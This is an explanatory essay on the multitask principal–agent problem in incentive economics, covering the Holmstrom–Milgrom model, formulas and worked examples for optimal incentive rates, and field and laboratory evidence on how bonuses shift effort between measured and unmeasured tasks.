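# The multitask principal–agent problem: designing incentives when only part of the work can be measured

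## The problem and the standard model

In the economics of incentives, the multitask principal–agent problem arises when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. The principal sets the reward for the work, and the agent does the work and chooses how to divide effort among its parts. Pay that depends on the measured parts gives the agent a reason to work on those and neglect the rest, so measured performance can improve while the job as a whole is done worse. Economists study how strong the reward should be in that case, and what the principal might change instead of the reward.

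*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the problem its standard model. Its opening example was a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters thought such pay would make teachers work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the narrow basic skills that standardised exams cover, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and students' ability to speak and write well. They preferred a fixed wage over pay based only on test scores. Their argument applies even to hardworking, honest teachers who care about curiosity, because their time is limited and the bonus rewards them for spending more of it on drilling.

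Some teachers do cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed test answers to a geography class to improve a performance rating. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes a larger scandal in Atlanta, where an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. But he thinks the debate over test-based pay is more about drawbacks such as teaching to the test, which breaks no rules, than about cheating.

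Management writers had described the pattern well before economists modelled it. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 essay, collected cases from universities, medicine, sport and business. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained about underpayments but usually kept quiet about overpayments, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blamed such results partly on managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and their attention to the most visible parts of a job.

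He allowed for other causes, including hypocrisy, where the people who set the reward are sometimes getting the behaviour they really want. Boettger and Greer (1994) went further in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that an apparently inconsistent reward can be sensible because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A principal cannot tell from an anecdote which description fits a given case, and needs a model to decide how far to weaken a reward that is doing some good and some harm.

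### The model

The agent chooses a list of efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each of *n* tasks. These efforts produce a benefit B(t) for the principal and impose a private cost C(t) on the agent. As effort rises, the benefit grows at a decreasing rate and the cost grows at an increasing rate.

The principal cannot observe t. What the principal sees is a set of performance measures, or signals, x = t + ε, where ε is noise: variation that the agent does not control, normally distributed around zero. In the school, t₁ might be effort spent on basic skills and t₂ effort spent on curiosity and expression. The test supplies x₁. Nothing supplies x₂, which is the same as saying that the noise in x₂ has infinite variance. The benefit B need not appear among the signals at all, and in teaching it plainly does not, since nobody can write a contract on the value of a child's education. (The general version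 also admits signals that mix several tasks together, or that the agent can manipulate.)

Pay is linear in the signals:

w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β

Each α is the strength of the incentive on one measure, meaning the amount pay rises when that measure rises by one unit. β is a fixed sum.

The agent dislikes risk, while the principal is indifferent to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the agent the utility function −e^(−rw), where w is now pay net of the cost of effort and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. With this function and normal noise, an uncertain payment is worth exactly its average minus a risk premium of ½r times its variance. If the noise in the different measures is independent, the variance of pay is α₁²σ₁² + … + αₙ²σₙ², where σᵢ² is the variance of the noise in measure i. Doubling the rate on one measure therefore quadruples the part of the risk premium that comes from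 that measure.

The sure sum of money that the agent would value as highly as the job is

average pay − C(t) − ½r·Var(w)

and the principal expects B(t) minus average pay. Adding the two gives the total surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½r·Var(w)

Average pay has cancelled out, and β with it. A larger fixed sum moves money from the principal to the agent but does not change the agent's choice of effort, because the agent receives it whatever happens. It does not change the agent's attitude to risk either, since r in this utility function does not depend on wealth. The parties can therefore choose the α's to maximize the total and then use β to divide it. This simplification depends on the utility function. If a richer agent minded risk less, the fixed sum would affect the best α's.

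The agent raises effort on each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. This means αᵢ = Cᵢ, where αᵢ is the pay for one more unit of effort on task i and Cᵢ is the marginal cost of that effort. The principal chooses the α's to maximise total surplus, knowing that the agent will respond this way.

### The best rate for a single task

With one task the problem has a short solution. The agent's condition is α = C′(t), and the surplus is B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ². Suppose the principal raises α slightly. Effort rises by 1/C″ for each unit of α, as one finds by differentiating the agent's condition. Each extra unit of effort adds B′ − C′ to the surplus, which is B′ − α. Meanwhile the risk premium grows by rασ². At the best rate the gain and the loss are equal:

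(B′ − α)/C″ = rασ²

and rearranging gives

**α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²)**

If the agent does not mind risk (r = 0) or the measure has no noise (σ² = 0), the rate equals B′, the value to the principal of an extra unit of effort. The agent then chooses the first-best effort, the level the parties would have agreed on if effort were observable. Otherwise the rate is lower, and it falls as risk aversion, noise, or C″ increases. C″ measures how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. Holmström explains that 1/C″ is the agent's responsiveness to pay, and that there is little point in imposing risk on an agent who will hardly work harder in response.

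Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of a salesperson's effort brings one more sale on average, worth $30 to the firm. The cost of effort is t²/2 dollars, so C″ = 1. If r = 0.005 and the noise in monthly sales has a standard deviation of 10, then rC″σ² = 0.005 × 1 × 100 = 0.5, and the best commission is 30/1.5 = $20 a sale. The table compares this commission with other rates, and its last column repeats the calculation with noise twice as large.

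| Commission per sale | Effort | Benefit | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus | Surplus if noise doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 10 | $300 | $50 | $25 | $225 | **$150** |
| $20 | 20 | $600 | $200 | $100 | **$300** | $0 |
| $30 | 30 | $900 | $450 | $225 | $225 | −$450 |

A $20 commission pays the salesperson an average of $400 a month, of which $100 is left after the cost of effort and the risk premium. If another job would be worth $250, the firm must add a fixed sum of $150 and keeps $50 of the $300 surplus. If the salesperson's alternatives are worth nothing, the firm can charge $100 for the position and keep all $300. The best commission is $20 in either case. If the noise doubles, the best commission falls to $10, and a firm that still paid the full $30 would do far worse than one that paid no commission.

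With several tasks, the same formula gives each rate separately if the noise in each measure is independent and work on one task does not change the cost of work on another. The second condition fails for the teacher, whose hours are limited.

### The missing incentives, and the weak evidence on risk

The one-task theory does not explain why most employees receive fixed pay. Its formula sets the incentive rate close to the full value of the work when the measure is good and the worker is responsive, and above zero even when the measure is mediocre. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the example of home remodelling, where contracts seldom reward finishing on time even though builders are often late and lateness can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts commonly include such rewards, so the reason cannot be that the clause is too hard to write.

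The one-task model can produce a fixed wage if even the first unit of effort is unpleasant. Any positive effort then requires an incentive rate of at least C′(0), so the risk premium jumps from zero to at least ½r[C′(0)]²σ², which may be too much to pay for a small job. But this hardly explains fixed wages across whole occupations, many of which have decent output measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation was that a fixed wage can be best when an unmeasured task competes for the worker's attention.

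A more direct test of the formula is whether incentives are weaker where risk is greater. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed the studies and found little evidence that they are. The studies of executives were the most favourable to the prediction, but only three of the eleven found the expected negative relation, while three found a positive one and five found nothing statistically significant. All three studies of sharecroppers, farmers who keep a share of the crop, found that their share was larger where returns were more variable. Franchising an outlet gives its operator strong incentives, and three of five studies found that firms were more likely to franchise where risk was higher. The other two found no relation.

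Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty changes the job as well as the measure of performance. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes the decisions, checks that the local manager carries them out and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it does not know what the manager should do, so it delegates the decisions. It also ties the manager's pay to the project's profit, because otherwise the manager could choose the most agreeable work.

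Prendergast's model assumes risk-neutral agents, so the firm need not pay them to bear risk. The agent, unlike the principal, can see which of several tasks will pay off best. If two tasks have the same expected return, and their actual returns are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the better one exceeds that expected return by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. Greater uncertainty therefore makes it more valuable to let the agent choose, and makes the firm more likely to pay for output. The result can reverse if output measures are also easier to falsify in uncertain places, as accounts might be in Armenia. Prendergast therefore expects pay for output to become more common with uncertainty only where output measures are good, as in sharecropping and franchising.

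This evidence is a serious problem for using the formula to predict which jobs carry incentive pay. It is less of a problem for the claim that noise makes a given incentive more costly, because the studies mostly measured the variability of profits, share prices or harvests, while σ² in the formula is the error in a measure when the job is held fixed. Prendergast does not deny that risk is costly; he argues that other effects of uncertainty can outweigh that cost. The evidence is even less of a problem for the multitask results, since Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion is not essential to them. A risk-neutral agent can also misdirect effort if the principal's benefit cannot be measured well enough to base pay on it.

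### Why the model assumes linear pay

Nothing so far shows that pay should be linear in output. A bonus for reaching a target is just as simple, and one theoretical result seems to support a more extreme nonlinear scheme. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that, when noise is normal and the agent controls only average output, a principal can come as close as desired to the first-best by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe punishment for extremely bad results. Such results are overwhelmingly more likely when the agent has slacked, so a diligent agent will almost never be punished. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic and took it as a sign that the model gave the agent too few choices.

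In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) modelled an agent who works over a period and can watch the results come in. Under a monthly sales target, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, does best to delay sales until the next month. A constant commission removes the reason to delay, because the next sale always earns the same amount. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in this setting the best contract is linear in the final totals and the agent's effort stays constant. According to Edmans and Gabaix in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, the proof requires exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normal noise and continuous time.

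Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, gave a different argument for linear contracts. His principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and judges a contract by the worst that could happen. Suppose the agent receives a third of output and has a known action worth 400 to them. They will choose another action only if it is worth at least as much to them, so their expected pay is at least 400. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, and so can expect at least 800. Carroll proved that no other single contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, later showed that choosing at random among linear contracts can give a better guarantee.

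Carroll's theorem does not justify the multitask model's use of linear contracts. He warns that the linear contract with the best guarantee is generally not the one that is best when the principal knows the agent's options, as the standard model assumes. His guarantee also depends on paying the agent a share of the output the principal cares about. A school that pays by test scores cannot do this, so a linear contract based on those scores does not carry his guarantee.

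Linear pay is better defended here on modest grounds. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profit builds up from steady effort, and they admitted applying it more widely because it was so easy to work with. The model leaves out target bonuses and agents whose tolerance for risk changes with their wealth. But it allows a clean comparison of rates, showing how far the reward on one task should fall because another task, measured poorly or not at all, draws on the same effort.

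## Choosing how strongly to reward the measured task

A school that can pay teachers only for test scores has one rate to choose. As before, t₁ is effort on basic skills, which the test measures, and t₂ is effort on curiosity and expression, which nothing measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the best rate using the same steps as for a single task.

The teacher again chooses effort on basic skills so that C₁ = α₁. Effort on curiosity earns nothing, so the teacher stops at the point where any more would be a burden, which is where C₂ = 0. The derivation therefore applies only to a teacher who does some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

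Suppose the school raises α₁ slightly, and t₁ goes up. The effect on t₂ depends on C₁₂, the amount by which one more unit of effort on either task adds to the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. An extra hour of drilling makes an hour on curiosity more tiring, so C₂ rises above zero and the teacher cuts t₂ until C₂ is back at zero. Cutting t₂ by one unit lowers C₂ by C₂₂, so the teacher cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ units for each unit added to t₁. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements and t₂ rises with t₁.

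An extra unit of t₁ is therefore worth B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the school: its own value, less the value of the work it displaces. This takes the place of B′ in the one-task formula. The term C″ changes too. Because the teacher can adjust t₂ while raising t₁, the marginal cost of t₁ climbs by only C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ per unit. At the best rate the gain from paying slightly more equals the addition to the risk premium:

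(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α₁) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = rα₁σ₁²

and rearranging gives

**α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]**

If work on one task does not affect the cost of the other, C₁₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the one-task version. If the tasks are substitutes, the numerator falls by an amount that grows with the value of the unmeasured task. If they are complements, the numerator rises and the best rate can exceed B₁, the full value of the measured work.

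None of this depends on risk. With a perfect measure (σ₁² = 0) or a risk-neutral agent (r = 0), the denominator is 1 and the best rate is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. This is zero when the displaced work is worth as much as the work that displaces it, and negative when it is worth more. A negative rate is seldom useful, because an agent can usually make a measure worse without effort. A teacher whose pay fell as scores rose could tell the class to leave the answers blank. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in such cases the best rate is zero, even though the task is valuable and the measure of it is perfect.

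The rate should usually be lower when the tasks are substitutes, but it can be higher if the measure is noisy and the unmeasured task has little value. An agent who can take effort from another task responds more strongly to pay, which is an advantage when the other task hardly matters. For example, suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ₁² = 1, and that a unit of effort is worth 1 on the measured task but only 0.1 on the unmeasured one. The best rate is then 0.50 if the tasks are independent and 0.54 if C₁₂ is ½.

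Safety on an oil rig is such a task. Holmström suggests that pressure for measurable results was probably one of several causes of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, whereas a short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk at the time. A principal who judged B₂ by the harm such delays usually cause would greatly underestimate it and so set α₁ too high.

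### A worked example

Suppose the agent's cost is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each task harder the more of it the agent does. The middle term makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½. The last term represents the agent's liking for work, which outweighs the burden when effort is low. The measure of task 1 has no noise, and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal.

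The agent's two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = α₁ and t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0. Solving them gives t₁ = (2 + 4α₁)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2α₁)/3 for rates α₁ between 0 and 1. The table lists the results for three rates. The last column uses the same efforts but values a unit of the unmeasured task at 2.

| Rate on task 1 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Surplus, task 2 worth 1 | Surplus, task 2 worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
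| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | **2.67** |
| ½ | 1.33 | 0.33 | **2.17** | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the principal moved from a fixed wage to a rate of 1, measured performance would triple and total effort would rise from 1.33 to 2. The surplus would not change, because the agent would drop the second task and work too hard on the first.

The formula gives a best rate of 1 − 1 × ½ = ½. Holmström explains why the principal should cut the rate from 1 even though the measure is perfect. At a rate of 1, the last unit of effort on task 1 costs the agent what it is worth, so the parties lose nothing by giving it up. The effort that moves to task 2 is worth 1 per unit and, at the margin, costs the agent nothing. At a rate of ½ the surplus is 2.17, below the 2.67 the parties could reach if they could contract on both efforts directly.

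If task 2 is worth 2 per unit, the formula gives 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so a fixed wage is best. But it achieves a surplus of only 2.67, while the first-best surplus is now 4.67, because the principal cannot get more than 0.67 units of the more valuable work.

If the cross term has the opposite sign, the tasks are complements, and when both are again worth 1, the formula gives 1 + ½ = 1.5. The principal should pay more for measured effort than it is worth directly, because each unit also brings half a unit of unmeasured effort. This model would fit teachers if children who read fluently were easier to interest in stories and arguments. Opponents of test-based pay assume that drilling leaves less time and energy for everything else. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the sign of C₁₂, and someone can favour test-based pay without thinking curiosity unimportant.

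The formula finds the best rate only among those that keep the agent working on both tasks, so it can miss a better one. If the cross term rises from ½ to 0.8, with both tasks worth 1, the formula gives a rate of 0.2 and a surplus of 1.72. A rate of 1 makes the agent abandon task 2 but gives a surplus of 2.00. In this example, once the cross term exceeds 0.6, the principal does better to give up the unmeasured task and pay the full value of the measured one. Strong substitution therefore favours a weak incentive only if the principal cannot do without the unmeasured work.

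A principal may also have some measure of the second task, though a bad one. Holmström's example is a firm that can count sales exactly but knows its reputation only through customer feedback. Unhappy customers complain more often than happy ones write in, and some important customers have no time to do either. If task 1 has a perfect measure and task 2 a noisy one, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general solution gives

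α₂ = B₂ / (1 + rC₂₂σ₂²)

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × rC₁₂σ₂² / (1 + rC₂₂σ₂²)

The rate on the noisy measure is the one-task rate. The rate on the perfect measure equals B₁ if the other measure is also perfect, and falls towards B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ as the other measure's noise grows without limit. In the worked example with rσ₂² = 1, the principal should pay ½ for measured performance on task 2, and should raise the rate on task 1 to ¾ from the ½ that was best when task 2 had no measure. The surplus rises from 2.17 to 2.42, which closes half of the gap to the first-best. A poor measure of the neglected task can therefore be worth having partly because it makes it safe to reward the other task more strongly.

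### The equal compensation principle

In the worked example, the agent did some of both tasks, even though one paid ½ and the other nothing, because the tasks tired them in partly separate ways. The marginal cost of one could therefore rise above that of the other. Many jobs lack this separation. If the agent has a block of time and an hour is equally tiring on either task, the cost of effort depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂), and the tasks are perfect substitutes. Their marginal costs are then always equal, so any difference in pay leads the agent to spend every hour on the better-paid task.

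Under the equal compensation principle, an agent works on two tasks only if the last unit of effort on each brings the same reward relative to its burden on the agent. The name comes from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1992 textbook, *Economics, Organization and Management*. In *Incentive Pay*, lecture slides that follow the textbook, MacKie-Mason (2008) gives the example of a programmer paid by lines of working code, who will tend to write no documentation, do little testing and produce bloated programs. The principle covers every kind of reward, including grades. He also mentions that students graded only on exams may not prepare for class discussion.

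Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied agents who find an hour on one task λ times as burdensome as an hour on the other. Such an agent will do both tasks only if the more burdensome one pays λ times as much. If λ = 1.1, a contract that paid the same for each would get no work on the more burdensome task.

If both tasks have measures and the principal needs both, perfect substitution forces the two rates to be equal, and the noise in either measure then affects both of them. Let p be the value of one more unit of total effort when the agent divides it well. With independent noise, the best common rate is

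α = p / [1 + rC″(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

In the earlier example, the best commission for the salesperson was $20 a sale, with r = 0.005, C″ = 1 and a standard deviation of 10 in monthly sales. Suppose the firm also needs that person to look after existing customers, that a unit of well-divided effort is still worth $30, and that the measure of customer care has a standard deviation of 30. The best rate on each measure is now 30/(1 + 0.005 × 1,000) = $5. The commission on sales has fallen by three-quarters, even though sales are measured as accurately as before. As the measure of care gets noisier, the common rate approaches zero. If there is no measure of care, its rate must be zero, so keeping the rates equal means paying no commission on sales either.

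### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling so rarely reward finishing on time. Let t₁ be the attention a contractor gives to timely completion, which the homeowner can measure. Let t₂ be the attention given to courtesy, detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot measure in a form fit for a contract. Their Proposition 1 makes the following assumptions:

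- Both kinds of attention are valuable, but the unmeasured kind is essential: B(t₁, 0) = 0 for every t₁. Prompt work done without any care is worth nothing.
- The tasks are perfect substitutes, with cost C(t₁ + t₂).
- The contractor likes working up to a point. The cost is lowest at some total t̄ greater than zero, where C′(t̄) = 0.
- A contractor who is indifferent between several ways of dividing the time uses the one that the homeowner prefers.

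The best linear contract therefore pays a fixed wage, with no reward for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

Under a fixed wage, pay does not depend on effort, so the contractor works the most agreeable total, t̄, and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. The homeowner picks the division with the greatest benefit, B*, which is greater than zero because the contractor gives some time to the essential task. There is no risk premium, so the surplus is B* − C(t̄).

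Suppose instead that the contract pays any positive rate for timeliness. Moving an hour from care to speed raises the contractor's pay without changing the cost of effort, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. Then t₂ = 0 and the benefit is zero, so the surplus is minus the cost of effort, less any risk premium. Since C(t̄) is the minimum cost of effort, the surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is below B* − C(t̄).

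A negative rate makes the contractor spend t̄ on care and no time on timeliness. But the homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage, without compensating the contractor for risk. So a negative rate can do no better than a fixed wage, and a positive rate does worse. The argument holds even when r is zero, because the loss comes from the division of time.

An invented example shows how abruptly the surplus falls once speed is rewarded. Suppose the benefit is 4√(t₁t₂) and the cost is ½T² − 2T, where T is total effort. Under a fixed wage, the contractor works 2 units, one on each task, and the surplus is 6. With the smallest positive rate, the contractor still works about 2 units but spends them all on speed. The benefit drops to zero and the surplus falls to 2, which comes entirely from the contractor's enjoyment of the work. At a rate of 1, the contractor works 3 units and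 the surplus is 1.5.

The two-task formula agrees with the proposition. Under perfect substitution, C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are equal, so the formula reduces to B₁ − B₂. A homeowner who needs some of each kind of attention will ask for the hours to be divided so that one more hour is worth the same on either, which makes B₁ − B₂ zero.

The proposition is a plausible but untested account of building contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor quality and then reward speed without losing care. They also admit a rival explanation, that homeowners change their designs so often during the work that the changes would nullify a deadline clause. Piece rates in manufacturing follow a similar pattern, in that they are relatively rare and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. Under the same model, rewarding people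 for their individual projects would be risky if they also contribute to a team in ways that are hard to trace, which may be why piece rates suit large hierarchies badly.

### What the result requires of the agent

Assuming that people do some work without incentives can reverse the advice when there are two tasks. The assumption makes little difference in a one-task model. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that what the agent would do without incentives does not affect the best contract in that model, so economists usually assume for convenience that the agent would do nothing. If the liking for work, −(t₁ + t₂), is removed from the two-task worked example, the agent does none of task 2 at any incentive rate of zero or above. An incentive on task 1 then has nothing to displace, and the best rate rises from ½ to 1. The consequences are worse in the home contractor example, because t̄ becomes zero.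 The contractor does no work for a fixed wage, and will not take care however strongly speed is rewarded.

Besides enjoyment, professional pride, concern for the pupil or client, and fear of a bad reputation would make people more willing to do the unmeasured task without extra pay. Whatever the reason, the case for weak incentives depends on how much of the unmeasured work people would do under a fixed wage. If teachers already neglect their pupils' curiosity, a school cannot protect it by refusing to pay for test scores.

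The assumption that an indifferent agent follows instructions is harder to defend. Under perfect substitution, a fixed wage gives the contractor no reason to favour either task, and the proposition assumes that the homeowner then chooses between them. Suppose the contractor is otherwise indifferent but finds fast work slightly more satisfying, by an amount worth one cent an hour. In the model, that preference has the same effect as a one-cent bonus for speed, and care falls to zero. The homeowner could cancel the preference with a one-cent penalty for speed, but only if they knew which way the contractor leaned.

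Ederer and colleagues analyzed that case. Their agent is equally likely to be a type that finds task 1 easier or a type that finds task 2 easier, and the principal cannot tell which. The principal wants balanced effort, so the benefit is a weighted average in which the smaller effort counts more. If it counts three times as much, an agent who divides 10 units evenly produces a benefit of 5, while one who puts all 10 into a single task produces 2.5. Equal rates leave the agent willing to balance the tasks if they are equally hard (λ = 1), but make each type work only on its easier task if λ is even slightly above 1.

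Offering a choice of contracts does not solve this. The principal must pay extra for task 1 to get an agent who dislikes it to do both tasks. But an agent who likes task 1 will find that contract even more attractive, choose it, and do only task 1. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of linear contracts with known rates gets both types to work on both tasks. If the principal values balance highly enough, the best achievable payoff drops abruptly as soon as λ exceeds 1.

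Similar trouble can arise even under an optimal contract. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, analysed jobs such as a manager's oversight of several projects, allowing the tasks to be substitutes or complements. They found that optimal schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. Ederer and colleagues describe this as a small change in the agent's preferences causing a large change in behaviour and a large loss to the principal. Bond and Gomes also found that effort is excessively concentrated across tasks, which leads to too little risk-taking.

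This makes the theory harder to apply, because the principal designs the contract around an estimate of the agent's preferences, and in these models a slightly wrong estimate can produce a badly wrong result. The effect is less severe in the worked example, where the tasks are only partial substitutes. If the agent's liking for task 2 falls by a tenth while the rate stays at ½, effort on that task falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The danger is greatest when the tasks compete for the same hours and the agent has little personal reason to do one rather than the other.

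The remaining assumption is that the tasks are substitutes, and whether they are depends on the job. Limited time makes this likely, but practice at one task can make another easier, and some workers may have time to spare. The theory gives the best rate for any value of C₁₂, but that value has to be measured in experiments and workplaces.

### Questions to answer before setting a rate

Holmström's most general lesson is that what the principal loses by rewarding one task depends on the incentives for all the others, so the principal should start by listing everything the job involves. For each task that no available measure covers, the principal should then estimate the loss if the agent stopped doing it. The one-task formula is a fair guide if that loss would be very small, but the home contractor's case is closer if the job would be worthless without the task.

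A principal who doesn't know how much of the unmeasured work the agent does now, on a fixed wage, cannot tell whether rewarding the measured task would displace any of it. The principal may be able to find out by inspecting a few jobs closely, even if inspection is too expensive or too open to dispute to base pay on.

The right strength of reward also depends on what the agent would give up to do more of the measured task. If the agent would give up leisure, a stronger reward does little harm to the rest of the job. The rate should be lower if the agent would take time from customers or pupils, and it can be higher if the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier. The accuracy of the measure is not enough to determine the rate. Holmström remarks that employees tend to like accounting measures they can control, such as costs, but such measures often cover too little of the job to justify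 a strong reward.

Holmström distinguishes two ways to encourage quality when it is the neglected task. The direct way is to pay something for it, even on a bad measure, and the indirect way is to reduce the reward for quantity. A principal can use both at once, as in the example with rates of ½ and ¾. The indirect way works best when the tasks compete closely for the agent's time.

Finally, the strength of the reward should depend on what else already rewards the measured task. Holmström notes that promotion and the wish to impress superiors can be strong enough incentives to make bonuses unnecessary, and that they favour the most visible work. A school that pays flat salaries but promotes teachers on their students' test results still rewards those results. To weaken that incentive, it would have to change how it promotes teachers, for instance by giving more weight to seniority.

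## How far effort shifts in experiments and workplaces

Experiments and workplace studies show how far a reward draws effort away from other work, but a fall in quality under a bonus does not show that the bonus was a mistake. Critics who use the multitask model against performance pay tend to treat three predictions as one: rewarded output will rise, unrewarded output will fall, and the principal will be worse off. These predictions are separate in the model. In the earlier worked example, a rate of ½ halved unmeasured effort and still raised the surplus.

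### Paying for quantity in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the closest workplace test of the model. The researchers offered bonuses to 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock modules. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made which, so a worker could be careless at little risk. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace it to its maker.

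Each session took about three days. After a baseline round of three to eight hours, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24% above baseline output. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The two groups then swapped. Bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

The bonus raised output by 25.6% over the baseline, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The thank-you letter alone raised it by 9.4%, so the money added 16.2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the three factories that normally paid by the hour, while the other two already paid a piece rate. The table gives the average results. The defect rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number a worker could have made.

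| Round | Units per hour, hourly-paid workers | Defect rate, hourly-paid workers | Units per hour, piece-rate workers | Defect rate, piece-rate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.8 | 1.90% | 568.1 | 0.132% |
| Thank-you letter | 89.4 | 2.37% | 575.5 | 0.123% |
| Bonus | 117.1 | 3.16% | 594.7 | 0.125% |

Comparing each worker's output under the bonus with their output under the letter, Hong and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised output by 29.0% for hourly-paid workers but only 3.7% for those on piece rates. Quality fell among the hourly-paid workers and did not detectably change among those on piece rates.

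The size of the fall in quality is less certain than its direction. The paper reports that the defect rate rose by 72.4% for all workers and 97.0% for the hourly-paid, but these figures are based on the logarithm of the defect rate. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours they worked, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added 0.0000001 to every defect rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1% is a much bigger change than going from 1% to 100%. They report that the result holds with other constants and with the plain defect rate. The average defect rate for hourly-paid workers rose by about a third, from 2.37% to 3.16%. For all workers, the difference in average defect rates between the bonus and the letter has a p-value of 0.06.

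Hong and colleagues think the piece-rate workers responded so little because they were already working near their limit. That fits the model if the marginal cost of effort rises ever more steeply. But nobody assigned the two kinds of base pay at random. The piece-rate workers all handled small parts of clock modules, while the hourly-paid workers mostly packed finished goods and made mistakes about 14 times as often at the start. The factories chose their pay systems to suit their main products, not these side jobs, which makes it less likely that different kinds of people had sorted themselves into the two groups. The jobs still differed, though, which may explain some of the difference in response.

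### Why quality often holds up

Most of the earlier studies that Hong and colleagues reviewed found little or no loss of quality, and they suspect this is often because the employer could observe quality. In Edward Lazear's well-known study of a windscreen company, installers on piece rates had to replace any windscreen they had fitted badly at their own expense, so their earnings depended on quality too. Tanjim Hossain and John List, two of Hong's colleagues, ran a more telling study in one of the same factories that Hong's team used. They offered a bonus for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no sign that workers sacrificed quality.

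In a third case, the comparison is within a single experiment. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid an economics journal's referees to submit their reports on time. The reports came faster, and the quality of the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names, did not suffer. The reports to authors, who did not know the names, became slightly shorter. A shorter report may be just as good, so this is weak evidence of a loss, but we would expect this pattern if reputation protects unrewarded work.

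Piece rates may also lead workers to think that their employer is checking quality. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2012), Omar Al-Ubaydli, Uri Gneezy, List and a colleague found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. One possible reason is that an employer who pays by the piece must be able to count the pieces, so a new worker might suppose that the employer can also check their quality. If so, the effect should fade once workers learn that nobody checks. The Fujian workers already knew how light the inspections were, which may be why the bonus did not lead them to take care.

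Fairness is another reason people do work that no contract rewards. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) tested this motive in a laboratory with students in Munich, who played principals and agents and had a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. Agents chose an effort between 1 and 10 on each of two tasks (t₁ and t₂). The principal's benefit was 10t₁t₂, so 12 units of effort were worth 360 tokens if the agent divided them evenly but only 200 if 10 went into one task and 2 into the other. Principals saw both efforts but could contract only on the first. They could offer a fixed wage with a piece rate for task 1, or a fixed wage with an unenforceable promise of a bonus.

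Agents on piece rates put an average of 8.95 units of effort into task 1 and 2.75 into task 2. Agents who had only the promise of a bonus divided their effort almost evenly. Total effort averaged 11.70 units under piece rates and 12.05 under the promised bonus, a difference that was not statistically significant.

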